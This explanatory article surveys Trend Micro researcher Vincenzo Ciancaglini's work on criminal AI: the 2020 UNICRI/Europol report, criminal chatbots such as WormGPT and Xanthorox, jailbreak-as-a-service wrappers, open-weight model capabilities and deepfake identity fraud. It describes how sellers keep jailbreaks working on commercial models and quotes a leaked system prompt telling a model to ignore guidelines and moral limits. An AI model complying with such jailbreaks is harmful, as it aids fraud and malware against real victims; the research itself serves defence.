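# Vincenzo Ciancaglini on criminal uses of AI and jailbreak-as-a-service

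## Ciancaglini's career and the 2020 report with UNICRI and Europol

Vincenzo Ciancaglini is a senior threat researcher at the cybersecurity company Trend Micro who studies how criminals use artificial intelligence. He has followed the subject since 2020, before ChatGPT existed, mostly with his colleague David Sancho. Nearly all his publications on it have co-authors. He and his colleagues monitor the places where criminals do business, record what sellers offer and at what prices, and try to determine whether the goods are real. Police, banks and AI companies can check alarming claims about AI crime against these findings. Trend Micro sells protection against the threats it describes, which is a reason to compare its findings with those from other sources.

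The cybercriminal underground is the forums, marketplaces and Telegram channels where criminals trade tools, data and services. Much of that trade is crime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools and skills to people who lack them. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text that answers requests in words or code. A criminal LLM is a chatbot that its sellers advertise to criminals as unrestricted, whatever model it runs on.

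Providers set rules about what their models should refuse, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer anyway. Jailbreak-as-a-service is a paid service that gives anonymous access to someone else's model with a maintained jailbreak already in place. Such a service can be little more than a wrapper, a program that passes a user's requests to another company's model and returns the answers. The wrapper accesses the model with an API key, a credential that the provider can revoke. The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off access in this way, because anyone can download the model's files and run them beyond the developer's control.

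A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that someone has made or altered with AI to depict a person falsely. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges must check a customer's identity before opening an account, a process called know your customer (KYC). This often includes a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is filming a real person rather than a recording or a synthetic image.

### From the deep web to AI agents

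According to his speaker biography at the security conference HITB, Ciancaglini holds master's degrees in telecommunications engineering from the Politecnico in Turin and in electrical engineering from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He worked for several years as a developer at a travel IT company in Sophia Antipolis, in the south of France, where he helped set up a lab to assess the business potential of new technologies. From 2009 to 2013 he did a doctorate at INRIA, the French national computer science institute. His thesis was about how to make separate peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers serve one another without a central server, work together. In 2012 he joined Trend Micro's Forward-Looking Threat Research team, which studies where technology will be in one to three years and, among other things, what criminals will do with it.

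His doctorate suited his early work there. The deep web is the part of the internet that search engines do not index. It includes darknets, which are networks such as Tor that require special software and hide who is talking to whom. Several darknets keep their directories of hidden sites in a peer-to-peer database. In 2013, *Deepweb and Cybercrime*, by Ciancaglini, Balduzzi and colleagues, compared Tor with two other darknets, I2P and Freenet, and with domain names from outside the internet's official naming system. Only Tor had attracted marketplaces of any size.

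They then compared prices on Tor with prices on Russian forums that anyone could reach over the ordinary internet. A stolen credit card cost $68.80 on average on Tor and $23.70 on the forums. These averages come from only a handful of shops each, so the exact gap means little, but the forums also had more goods and more transactions. The forums were busier partly because they need no extra software and partly because trust is harder to establish on Tor. Strong anonymity protects sellers from the police but also keeps them from building a reputation, and buyers of stolen goods have few other ways to spot a scammer. Copycat sites that imitated whole marketplaces added to this problem.

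The 2013 paper also proposed monitoring hidden sites by tracking which addresses were gaining popularity, scanning public text-sharing sites for new ones, saving a copy of each site before it vanished, and building profiles of sellers over time. Two years later, Balduzzi and Ciancaglini described a tool for this, their Deep Web Analyzer, in *Cybercrime in the Deep Web* (2015), a paper for the Black Hat Europe conference in Amsterdam. It collected addresses from Trend Micro's customer data, Reddit, Twitter and similar sources, and sent each request through whichever network the address belonged to. For Tor alone it ran 64 connections in parallel. An automated browser loaded every page and saved its text, links, email addresses and a screenshot, and the tool added new links to its queue. It also translated foreign pages into English and grouped their nouns by meaning, so that an analyst could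 quickly see what a page was about.

In two years, the researchers found almost 22,000 domains that served web pages and more than 100 that ran chat servers. The sites offered fake passports, stolen accounts, bitcoin laundering, drugs and contract killings. The analyzer also found malware infrastructure, including control servers for the banking trojan Vawtrak and ransom payment pages that CryptoLocker displayed in the victim's language. By counting the parameters in web addresses, the researchers noticed that two had become common within a week, one of them with more than 1,700 different values. They traced both to NionSpy, a program that was sending stolen credentials to a hidden site.

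Traffic from infected machines is stronger evidence than an advertisement, because it shows a crime in progress rather than just someone hoping to sell. Balduzzi and Ciancaglini wrote that they could vouch for the existence of the sites but not for the goods. They thought one "crowdsourced assassination" site was a hoax because it listed four names and had collected no money.

The AI research inherited both the method and the weakness. TrendAI's *Hype vs. Reality*, an article that Sancho and Ciancaglini published in August 2023, works from sales threads, price lists and buyers' comments on forums and Telegram, and counts a seller's failure to show a working product as evidence against it. (The name on the article is newer than the article: Trend Micro (2026) announced in March 2026 that its enterprise business would operate as TrendAI.)

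TrendAI credits Ciancaglini on nine articles from August 2023 to June 2026. Five are about the criminal underground's use of AI, and four are about the security of AI assistants and agents, meaning systems in which a model takes actions such as running code or querying a database.

The latest of the nine, TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You*, appeared on 24 June 2026, with Marco Balduzzi, Alfredo Oliveira and David Fiser as co-authors. It concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that makes such a tool available to a model, and developers usually pick servers from public directories. The four researchers crawled four of these directories between November 2025 and March 2026 and matched what they collected against an automated security audit. The audit flagged 5,832 of 9,695 servers. The researchers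 set aside 3,573 whose only issue was a lack of user authentication, which left 2,259 servers with 4,982 issues in total.

They wanted to know whether a cautious developer could avoid the bad servers by choosing popular, active or verified ones, but this apparently doesn't work. The average number of issues per server barely changed with the number of stars users had given it on GitHub, the code-sharing site, or with a directory's verification badge, and activity was no better a guide. The absolute counts deserve more caution than the comparison because the underlying audit used AI to find flaws, with manual checks on a random sample. The study builds on *Hunt Them All*, an earlier sweep of 19,000 server repositories, in which Oliveira and Fiser put the share of AI-identified vulnerabilities that are exploitable at 4.1%.

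### The 2020 report and its categories

Ciancaglini's work on AI crime begins with *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Trend Micro, the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) and Europol, the European Union's police agency. Ciancaglini, of Trend Micro, is listed first among its seven authors, followed by his colleagues Craig Gibson and David Sancho; Odhran McCarthy and Maria Eira of UNICRI; and Philipp Amann and Aglika Klayn of Europol's European Cybercrime Centre. The seven share credit for the whole text, so no claim in it can be attributed to him alone.

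The project started with the question "Has anyone witnessed any examples of criminals abusing artificial intelligence?" The three organisations combined their own material and held a workshop in March 2020. Participants came from the International Criminal Court, the Cybercrime Centre's advisory groups, and the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce, a group of investigators from several countries who work together at Europol.

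The 2020 report separates malicious "uses" of AI, where AI is the criminal's tool, from "abuses", where an existing AI system is the target. Training a model to guess passwords is a use, and hijacking someone's smart speaker is an abuse. The line has blurred since then. A criminal who jailbreaks a commercial chatbot to write a phishing email is both abusing the chatbot and using it. The distinction still helps identify who can intervene, because an abused system has an owner who can fix it.

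They also separated the present from the future, with documented cases in one half of the report and speculative scenarios in the other. The documented cases include things criminals had done or discussed, but also academic results and demonstrations. PassGAN, for instance, learned the patterns in leaked passwords and, by the report's figures, matched 51% to 73% more passwords than the standard cracking tool HashCat did alone. The present-day material on malware consists almost entirely of demonstrations by security researchers, such as IBM's DeepLocker, which hid a malicious program's trigger inside a neural network. The network produced the correct key to unlock the rest of the code only on the intended victim's machine, so an analyst who examined the file elsewhere couldn't read that code.

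Techniques like these prove that capable researchers could build such things, but not that criminals had done so. The report nevertheless calls them "proof that criminals are already taking steps to broaden the use of AI". The authors later investigated whether criminals had built them.

### Two searches for AI malware

The team reasoned that malware with built-in machine learning would probably contain pieces of a popular machine-learning framework, since few programmers write such software from scratch. They wrote rules for three frameworks, TensorFlow, PyTorch and RapidMiner, in YARA, a standard language for describing patterns in files. The TensorFlow rule matched copyright notices, folder names and a web domain from that project's code, and the PyTorch rule matched the line that loads the framework in a Python program. They ran the rules over past submissions to VirusTotal, a service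 that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines, and kept only files that at least two engines had flagged, to exclude harmless programs. Early searches found several files, all false positives. After the team refined the rules, the search found no files.

A program can also use AI remotely, by sending data to a cloud service. The team listed the AI services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Yandex and others, worked out the web addresses that programs use to reach them, and searched for those addresses in two Trend Micro databases. One held records of how malware samples had behaved under analysis, and the other held anonymised reports of connections that malicious software had made on customers' machines. Again they found nothing. The team suggested that attackers might avoid these services because the bills would grow with the size of the attack and a connection to a large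 provider might expose them.

The searches are decent evidence against the simplest version of the fear, that ordinary malware in wide circulation in 2020 carried a standard AI framework or called a well-known AI service directly. Trend Micro sees a lot of malware, so if this had been common, the searches should have found some trace of it.

The research could have missed rarer or more careful practices, and the design of the file search made it almost certain to miss some of them. The search counted only files that antivirus engines had already recognised as malicious, yet evading those engines is one of the main reasons a malware author would use AI. The report describes AVPASS, a research tool that disguised more than 5,000 samples of Android malware so well that no engine on VirusTotal detected them. If a criminal had used a similar tool, the search would have excluded the resulting files.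 The rules printed in the appendix are also narrower than the report's description of them. According to the text, a file needed at least two detections, but the printed rules require more than two. The text also describes a search for both Python scripts and compiled Windows programs, but the printed PyTorch rule accepts only scripts.

The cloud search also had a gap, because when malware sends data to the attacker's server and that server queries an AI service, the victim's machine never contacts the service. Neither search could detect a criminal who used AI to write code or choose targets and then released a conventional program.

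The authors partly conceded this, writing that nobody can prove for certain that such malware does not exist. In their conclusion, they called it plausible that developers were already using AI in ways analysts could not see. That may be true, but two searches that found nothing are not evidence for it.

### What the forums offered

The authors found more on the forums, though not much. They looked at the most popular threads about AI, machine learning and neural networks and judged the number of topics "not significant yet".

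The clearest example of a commercial product was XEvil 4.0, a program that used a neural network to solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to block bots. Russian-language forums advertised it for rent at 4,000 rubles a week (about $54 at the time) or 10,000 rubles a month (about $136). Opening thousands of fake accounts means solving thousands of these puzzles, and a flat fee makes that cheap.

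Other offers involved imitating human users on a large scale. One seller advertised a bot that played chosen songs on Spotify through many fake listeners, mixing in other tracks to make their taste in music believable, so that the plays earned money without alerting the company. Users of another forum discussed Instagram bots that would create fake followers and imitate how a person handles a phone. Video game players asked for "aimbots", which use image recognition to aim at opponents automatically.

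Much of the rest was not criminal software. Forum members shared free tools from GitHub and elsewhere, including one that used face recognition to find a person's social media accounts and one that analysed leaked passwords. One post advertised a tool that could clone a voice from a five-second recording. On the darknet forum Torum, someone asked how to get DeepExploit, an automated tool for testing a system's defences, to work. A post from April 2019 was about a cryptocurrency trading bot, a project that had seen little activity since.

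The people on these forums in 2020 were mostly borrowing AI, and when they paid for it, it was to commit an existing fraud faster. Trend Micro made a bolder claim in its press release of 19 November 2020, carried by UNICRI (2020). In it, Martin Roesler, who headed the Forward-Looking Threat Research team, said that cybercriminals had "always been early adopters of the latest technology" and that AI was no different. The report's evidence does not fit that remark well, and Ciancaglini and Sancho later argued something close to the opposite.

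### Forecasts and recommendations

The speculative half of the report covers scenarios ranging from criminals hijacking drones in flight to driverless cars stuck inside a ring of misleading road markings. A closing case study covers deepfakes, including their possible use against know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The forecasts most relevant to Ciancaglini's later work concern services, scams and text.

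*Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that "AI-as-a-service" would lower the barrier to entry for crime. An AI tool is expensive to create, because it requires expertise and training data, but cheap to share. Its creator can recover the investment by renting it to many customers, who need no expertise of their own. Crime-as-a-service already worked this way, and the report expected AI to become another of the services sold.

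The report's forecast about scams also centres on costs, because the expensive part of an advance-payment fraud is the labour of writing back to people who will never pay. The report proposes that a scammer with a stock of old correspondence could train a model to recognise the usual replies, let it handle the first three email exchanges, and step in only for victims who looked ready to send money. It compares this to a company automating its first line of technical support. It also suggests that similar software could run phone scams, tracking which arguments work and adjusting the script.

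The 2020 report also covered GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that summer, which could write fluent prose, imitate a style from a few samples and turn a description into working code. It listed several possible criminal uses: phishing emails in less common languages, messages in the voice of a company's chief executive, and programs for people who could not program. It described GPT-3 as possibly "the next deepfake" in terms of impact. This was a good guess about which technology to watch but an odd comparison as a measure of crime, since the same report found few criminal cases of deepfakes outside non-consensual pornography. In August 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote in a TrendAI article that neither coding nor foreign languages remained a barrier to becoming a cybercriminal. They also based that judgement on reading forums, not on a count of new offenders. The tool that had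 lowered the barrier was ordinary ChatGPT, whereas the 2020 report had expected AI toolkits from underground markets.

The 2023 article makes the forecast look a little more prescient than it was. It says the 2020 report came out "just one week after" the announcement of GPT-3. The report dates GPT-3's release to June 2020, and the three organisations published it on 19 November, about five months later. Its reference list includes web pages consulted in mid-October, so its authors had time to look at what GPT-3 could do before they wrote about it.

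The report's recommendations are broad. It recommends that police and the security industry use AI to fight crime, and that they keep mapping the threats and ranking them by risk. Developers should build security and privacy into AI systems from the start, supported by technical standards. Governments should write rules that do not depend on any one technology and should tone down "politically loaded rhetoric" about AI in cybersecurity, which the authors thought could hamper the response to crime. The report also calls for public-private partnerships, public awareness campaigns and training.

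The list has no specific recommendations for the companies that rent out AI models. Elsewhere, the report's passage on the cloud search that found nothing recommends monitoring cloud services for connections from malware, in case the next generation of malware starts to use them. That passage does not cover criminals who open an account, or buy a stolen one, and type in a request.

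## Criminal chatbots and jailbreak-as-a-service

Ordinary chatbots refuse many of the requests a criminal would make, and using one directly could leave a trail for investigators. A criminal would ideally want a chatbot that refuses nothing and keeps no trace of its users.

Training a new model is the most expensive way to supply a criminal chatbot. Running an open-weight model is much cheaper but requires suitable hardware, and until recently open-weight models were clearly weaker than commercial ones. Reselling access to a commercial model such as ChatGPT requires little more than a wrapper and a jailbreak, but the seller depends on a company that wants to shut the service down. Ciancaglini and Sancho have argued since 2023 that most chatbots criminals sell are resold access to commercial models, and that many of the rest are scams targeting other criminals.

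### WormGPT and its imitators

WormGPT was the first criminal chatbot to become famous. Its author announced it in March 2023 on Hack Forums, an English-language hacking forum, and released it that June. It cost €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for €5,000. He insisted that it was not a jailbroken ChatGPT and told the journalist Brian Krebs that he had trained GPT-J 6B. This was a small, existing open-weight model, so even by his own account he had adapted someone else's work. He stopped selling WormGPT on 8 August 2023 and blamed the media attention. Sancho and Ciancaglini, writing for TrendAI that month, thought it was probably the only real custom model mentioned on Hack Forums.

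WormGPT may have earned less than the usual figure suggests. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an Indiana University study of criminal chatbots, traced two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses and reported income of $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That total seems to be a mistake, because it values 0.24 bitcoin at $26,783 and 2.41 ether at $1,542, when a whole bitcoin cost less than $31,000 throughout those weeks. The dollar amounts look like the prices of one bitcoin and one ether. At the exchange rates of the time, the 84 payments would have been worth roughly $11,000.

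The payments also continued for five weeks after the author said he had stopped selling. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT but never received access, and forum users reported the same. The income is evidence of demand, but some buyers probably got nothing.

Imitators appeared within weeks. On 22 July 2023, a Telegram channel called Cashflow Cartel began advertising an unnamed AI service for $90 a month, claiming more than 3,000 successful users. Five days later it was offering FraudGPT for $90 a month, DarkBARD for $100 a month, DarkBERT for $110 a month and lifetime access to DarkGPT for $200. By the end of August, all the original posts had gone.

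Sancho and Ciancaglini doubted that any of the four was a new model. WormGPT, a single custom model, had taken months of work, and this seller would have had to pay for four. They also found no proof that the products worked, only promotional material and demo videos. They guessed that the services used stolen accounts to pass requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard, with a jailbreak added. DarkGPT's one-off price suggested a simple script, since a seller with monthly computing bills would be unlikely to accept a single payment.

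Researchers at Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, negotiated with FraudGPT's seller on Telegram and eventually received a username and password that did not work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for a "crack" for the product's login page. The researchers concluded that there was no working product, and several other victims confirmed this.

Evil-GPT, a cheaper product that went on sale for $10 on 9 August 2023, gave a better idea of where the market was going. A forum user who claimed to have tested it said it needed an OpenAI key, which would make it a wrapper. Another user pointed out that a wrapper could still be worth the money if it came with a key unconnected to the buyer, a working jailbreak and a VPN to hide the buyer's location. Sancho and Ciancaglini predicted that criminals would sell this combination as a service, and that one group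 might specialise in maintaining the prompts for everyone else.

### What a subscriber pays for

In May 2024, the two researchers named the business jailbreak-as-a-service in TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*. Sellers offered an anonymised connection to a legitimate model, promised full privacy and guaranteed that they would keep the jailbreak working.

Each request goes out under the seller's API key, so the provider sees the seller's account instead of the customer's. But the seller can read every request and may keep a copy, so the customer has to rely on a criminal's promise of privacy instead of a company's privacy policy.

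The updates are the reason to subscribe. Providers keep disabling jailbreaks, and anyone who relies on free ones from a forum has to find a replacement each time. With a subscription, the seller finds each replacement once for all customers, and has a reason to do it quickly because customers can stop paying.

One-off buyers have less protection. On 4 January 2024, OpenAI retired two old models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which it could do without knowing that any criminal chatbots depended on them. According to Lin and colleagues, this shut down WolfGPT, which had sold for $150, as well as Evil-GPT and DarkGPT.

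The sellers of EscapeGPT and LoopGPT openly advertised them as working jailbreaks for OpenAI's models. LoopGPT did not have its own website. Its makers built it on FlowGPT, a legitimate site where anyone can pick a model, write standing instructions for it and publish the result as a chatbot.

BlackhatGPT's seller presented it as a new criminal model and published videos of it writing malicious code and scam scripts. One video showed the service's web address, where Sancho and Ciancaglini found a user interface that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI's API. The Indiana researchers paid for BlackhatGPT, which at $199 a month was the most expensive service in their study, and received nothing.

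Lin and colleagues managed to test nine services and found that price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT, at $120 a month, did worse than the $10 Evil-GPT at writing code, phishing emails and phishing sites. EscapeGPT did well, and the antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged none of its code that compiled. Its network traffic contained the name of the model behind it, GPT-3.5, and its jailbreak closely resembled one on a public website. Customers who paid about $65 a month for it could largely have put it together themselves.

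The products were also less dangerous than advertised. The team asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none worked. In a survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. These results are for 2023 models and are weak evidence of what a wrapper around a current model could do.

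In *Back to the Hype*, Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote that WormGPT had no successor because training a foundation model was still very expensive, while jailbreaking someone else's worked well enough. This is part of their wider argument that criminals weigh effort, risk and return. They did not rule out another attempt, because training was getting cheaper and open models were improving.

Two months later, in July 2024, Sancho and Ciancaglini reported in *Surging Hype* that criminal shops were again offering WormGPT, now in three versions labelled "original", "advanced" and "ultimate". The shops did not explain how the versions differed. DarkBERT had also returned. Among the newer services, DarkGemini could process pictures and TorGPT was advertised as able to generate images. The researchers judged most of the advertisements to be either jailbreak-as-a-service or scams, and wrote that they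 had "yet to see actual criminal LLMs". A year earlier they had thought WormGPT was probably one, and they did not explain why their view had changed.

### Xanthorox

Xanthorox was a harder case because it worked and its developer claimed to have built it independently. He announced it on Telegram in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums the following February. The web version cost $300 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency. An advanced package cost $2,500 a year and included custom training and round-the-clock support. The developer said Xanthorox ran on his own models and servers and used nothing from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. He also said it was for ethical hacking and security research, and he promoted it on GitHub and YouTube.

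In November 2025, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo described their tests of the chatbot Xanthorox in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. They first gave it the kinds of tasks a criminal might. It was good at writing code, and produced a program for running a concealed payload and a tool for disguising JavaScript, both effective and clearly commented. It was much less useful for finding information. The switch for internet access produced an error message, and the chatbot could not provide information about fairly recent software flaws or supply stolen data. They did not test whether it could make phishing sites, because the developer threatened to close the account of anyone who made one.

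The researchers then tried to work out what was behind the chatbot. They asked for its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any conversation starts, and it readily supplied them. The same text came back on repeated attempts and sometimes appeared unasked, so they were fairly confident that it was genuine. Much of it told the model to ignore guidelines and moral limits. The rest gave the model a flirtatious female persona, and the researchers could not see how that would be useful to a criminal. The chatbot's answers about its fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model, suggested that this too was meant to remove restrictions and reinforce the persona.

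This was odd for a private model. Someone with full control of a model has no need to jailbreak it, because they can start from one of the many free models without restrictions. A jailbreak suggests that somebody else set the model's restrictions. When the researchers asked what the underlying model was, the chatbot repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro. Google runs Gemini only on its own infrastructure and releases its downloadable models under a different name, Gemma.

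A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, since models often get such things wrong. The researchers partly allowed for this by writing that Xanthorox might use several models. They had less basis for inferring the exact version, Gemini Pro 1.0, from the chatbot's statement about how much text it could handle at once. The main conclusion has much better support, because Google investigated after the researchers sent it their findings and confirmed that Xanthorox had been "accessing our models" in violation of its rules. Google's reply did not mention a version or rule out other providers.

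Dependence on Google would also explain the product's limitations. A provider can monitor how customers use its models, so a reseller has to avoid anything that could reveal its business. Browsing criminal websites or customising the product in detail for crime would be risky. Sancho and colleagues consider this risk the main problem for any jailbreak-as-a-service that relies on a large provider. They mention that Trend Micro sells a filter to help providers detect such requests.

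### The market at the end of 2025

*An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, the fourth report in the series, by Ciancaglini and Sancho, describes a calmer market. New names still appeared, but no longer every week, and a handful of established sellers had lasted. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no homegrown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. They do not give the number of sellers or customers, so the consolidation is their impression as regular observers rather than a measurement.

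Several Telegram channels and FlowGPT chatbots used the WormGPT name, but the authors thought it very unlikely that any were connected to the original. One website with a similar name was seeking investment in a "next-generation unconstrained LLM" and claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, a figure the authors found suspicious. Another brand, DevilGPT, mostly collected links to other AI tools.

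KawaiiGPT, which security companies reported on in late November 2025, was a wrapper for DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2 that anyone could download free from GitHub. It undercuts services that charge $300 a month for similar functions, leaving them to compete on reliability, anonymity and support.

### Uncensored and open-weight models

The Indiana study seems at first to contradict Ciancaglini and Sancho, because Lin and colleagues found criminals using models that need no jailbreak. Their 212 samples were 14 services from underground markets and 198 public chatbots on FlowGPT and a similar site, Poe. They identified the underlying models by reading source code, watching network traffic and, in three cases, training a classifier to recognise a model from its answers. They named abuse of "uncensored" models and jailbreaking as the two main techniques.

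However, they counted OpenAI's old Davinci models as uncensored because these answered almost anything. Three of the four services they called uncensored ran on Davinci through OpenAI's own API. Only FreedomGPT used a downloadable model, a modified version of Meta's Llama 2. Of the 198 public chatbots, 196 ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, including 174 on GPT-3.5. So some sellers in 2023 did not use a jailbreak, but nearly all of them were still reselling another company's commercial model.

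The sample can't show how criminals in general used AI. FlowGPT and Poe offered a fixed choice of models, mostly commercial ones, and a criminal who runs a model at home has no reason to advertise it.

Besides the services on sale, Cisco Talos described criminals running uncensored models on their own machines, including WhiteRabbitNeo, which its makers market to security teams. But the researchers thought many criminals preferred to jailbreak legitimate models, because larger local models need powerful hardware and sellers of criminal models are often frauds. They gave no figures for any of these practices.

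In the Xanthorox article, Ciancaglini, Sancho and Gariuolo wrote that locally hosted models "still cannot match what major providers can offer". According to the fourth report, none of the uncensored models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, was as powerful as a fine-tuned Gemini like the one behind Xanthorox.

In 2023 this was true of the models criminals were using. Lin and colleagues found that the Davinci models wrote better malicious code and phishing material than the two downloadable models in their study. By late 2025 it was doubtful. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models were then about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If Xanthorox really used Gemini Pro 1.0, which Google launched in December 2023, criminals could probably have downloaded something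 better by then, although the versions hobbyists had stripped of refusals may have been weaker than the best open models.

The gap between open-weight and closed models was still small at the end of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Raschka noted that companies may have had stronger private models sooner, but criminals cannot rent those either.

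Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Lee and Barry (2026) measured the hacking lag for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older models and found a similar lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open model overall may also be a poor choice for hacking. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that its developer, Moonshot, deliberately reduced its ability to write working exploits before releasing the files.

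A six-month lag matters little for most of what these services advertise, such as phishing emails and simple malicious code, because criminals were already paying to use GPT-3.5 for that in 2023. Open models can now also do harder work. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per attack.

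These models also come close to what criminals originally wanted. In an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Users can also host such models privately without sending data to the developer, which The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* lists as an advantage for legitimate users.

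Hardware is now a stronger reason than quality for criminals to rent access to a model. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, while a top graphics card for home use has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Some smaller models fit on consumer graphics cards, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that these matched the best AI from a year earlier or less. A criminal who wants the largest models still has to rent servers, which creates a new trail, or pay someone else for access.

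Downloadable models are no longer too weak for most criminal purposes, but criminals may still find it easier to subscribe to a service. A seller could now host an open-weight model and charge for anonymous access, with no jailbreak to maintain and no outside provider able to revoke an API key. KawaiiGPT already relied partly on the open-weight models DeepSeek and Kimi-K2.

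## Deepfakes, identity fraud and bank customer checks

Deepfakes were well known by 2020, but few criminals used them for fraud. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol cited a September 2019 count by the AI firm Deeptrace, in which 96% of about 15,000 deepfake videos online were pornographic.

In the best-known fraud in their report, a caller used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice, and the head of a UK energy firm sent nearly £200,000 to a Hungarian bank account. This happened in March 2019. The security company Symantec knew of three successful frauds of this kind, including this one. Another criminal used real audio instead of AI, taking it from a public interview with a former Europol director to demand €10,000 from a victim. The victim discovered the fraud after phoning Europol to ask about getting the money back.

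The 2020 report also contains an early mention of attacks on banks' customer checks, in which criminals manipulated a video stream in real time to show a fake identity document. The report calls the evidence anecdotal and does not name a bank or give any figures.

One way to swap faces uses two kinds of neural network, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short description of features such as the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, and the decoder learns to rebuild the picture from that description. A developer trains one encoder on pictures of two people and a separate decoder for each person. The program then compresses a picture of the first person and rebuilds it with the second person's decoder, which produces the second person's face with the first person's expression and angle. For a video, the program repeats this for every frame.

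The method needed many pictures, and in 2020 a service that needed only 250 was newsworthy. By mid-2024, Sancho and Ciancaglini were seeing advertisements for programs that supposedly needed only one or a few. Some were advertised as working during live video calls.

### Voices before video

In August 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote for TrendAI that convincing deepfake video was still a bad investment for criminals. Anyone with the right computer could make a passable deepfake fairly quickly, but one that looked completely real could take many hours of professional editing. They cited a survey of video products on underground forums by the security company Intel 471. Some products cost about $500 and the most expensive cost several times the usual price, but none of the samples was entirely convincing. Sancho and Ciancaglini knew of no criminal business that could repeatedly earn back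 the cost of making more convincing videos.

They expected fake voices to spread sooner because they were much easier to make convincing. A criminal needs recordings of the person, but executives often speak in public. By May 2024, the two researchers wrote for TrendAI that a few seconds of speech was normally enough, and that social media often supplied it. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had also pointed out that a spam filter may stop a fraudulent email, but an ordinary phone call goes through no automated check.

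Six months after the 2023 article, it emerged that a Hong Kong company had lost $25 million after an employee joined a video conference in which an executive and other senior colleagues were all fake. The case shows that one success could pay for extensive editing and many failed attempts, though it does not refute an argument about repeatable business. In May 2024, the two researchers still thought that video could not fool people who knew the person being impersonated well, and that criminals preferred audio for targeted attacks.

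### Services for passing identity checks

The same May 2024 article for TrendAI described criminal deepfake services as "finally emerging". Sellers displayed portfolios, usually of fake celebrity pictures and videos, and charged from about $10 an image to $500 a minute of video, sometimes more. The 2020 report had already mentioned deepfake services at "modest prices" in underground markets, so the more important change was that some sellers now specialised in bypassing know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

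Besides the liveness check, a remote identity check usually tests whether the identity document is genuine and whether the applicant's face matches the photo on it. A stolen document may pass as genuine, but the thief's face does not match the photo. Sellers claimed they could solve this problem by taking a stolen identity card from the customer and making a picture of a nonexistent person holding it. Some sellers guaranteed success at particular cryptocurrency exchanges. Ciancaglini and Sancho did not report any test of these guarantees, so they are evidence of a market but not of how often the product works.

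The 2020 report advised banks to judge the source of a submission as well as the image. It warned that a manipulated photo or video might be impossible to recognise, but that a criminal who opens accounts in bulk leaves other traces. For example, if several applications with different faces come from one internet address, the bank has reason to be suspicious however good each picture is. This advice is still useful because it does not depend on detectors keeping up with the fakes.

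### The July 2025 report

TrendAI's *Deepfake It 'til You Make It*, by Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini, is the team's fullest study of deepfake crime. The three researchers reversed the 2023 judgement on cost and now thought that even the most expensive tools cost only a fraction of what a successful attack could earn. Voice services started at $5 a month, although the best cost more than $1,000. Some face-swapping programs were free, and one online service charged $10 a video. Most of these tools were ordinary products for people who make videos or audiobooks.

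Cheap, legitimate software also changed what criminals sold each other. Some of the criminal deepfake tools the team saw in 2024 had fallen out of use by 2025, perhaps because general-purpose software had made them obsolete. Forum members now shared or sold instructions for using that software. In December 2024, one seller offered a package for identity checks that included a manual, programs and personal help. A month later, another claimed to have beaten the checks at two cryptocurrency exchanges. As in the market for criminal chatbots, legitimate developers supplied the technology and criminals sold easier ways to use it.

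Sancho and colleagues thought passing know-your-customer (KYC) checks was the most common use of deepfakes in the criminal underground, probably because criminals can launder money through anonymous exchange accounts. A deepfake that works at one bank may also work at others, so banks would have a better chance of spotting it if they compared suspicious applications.

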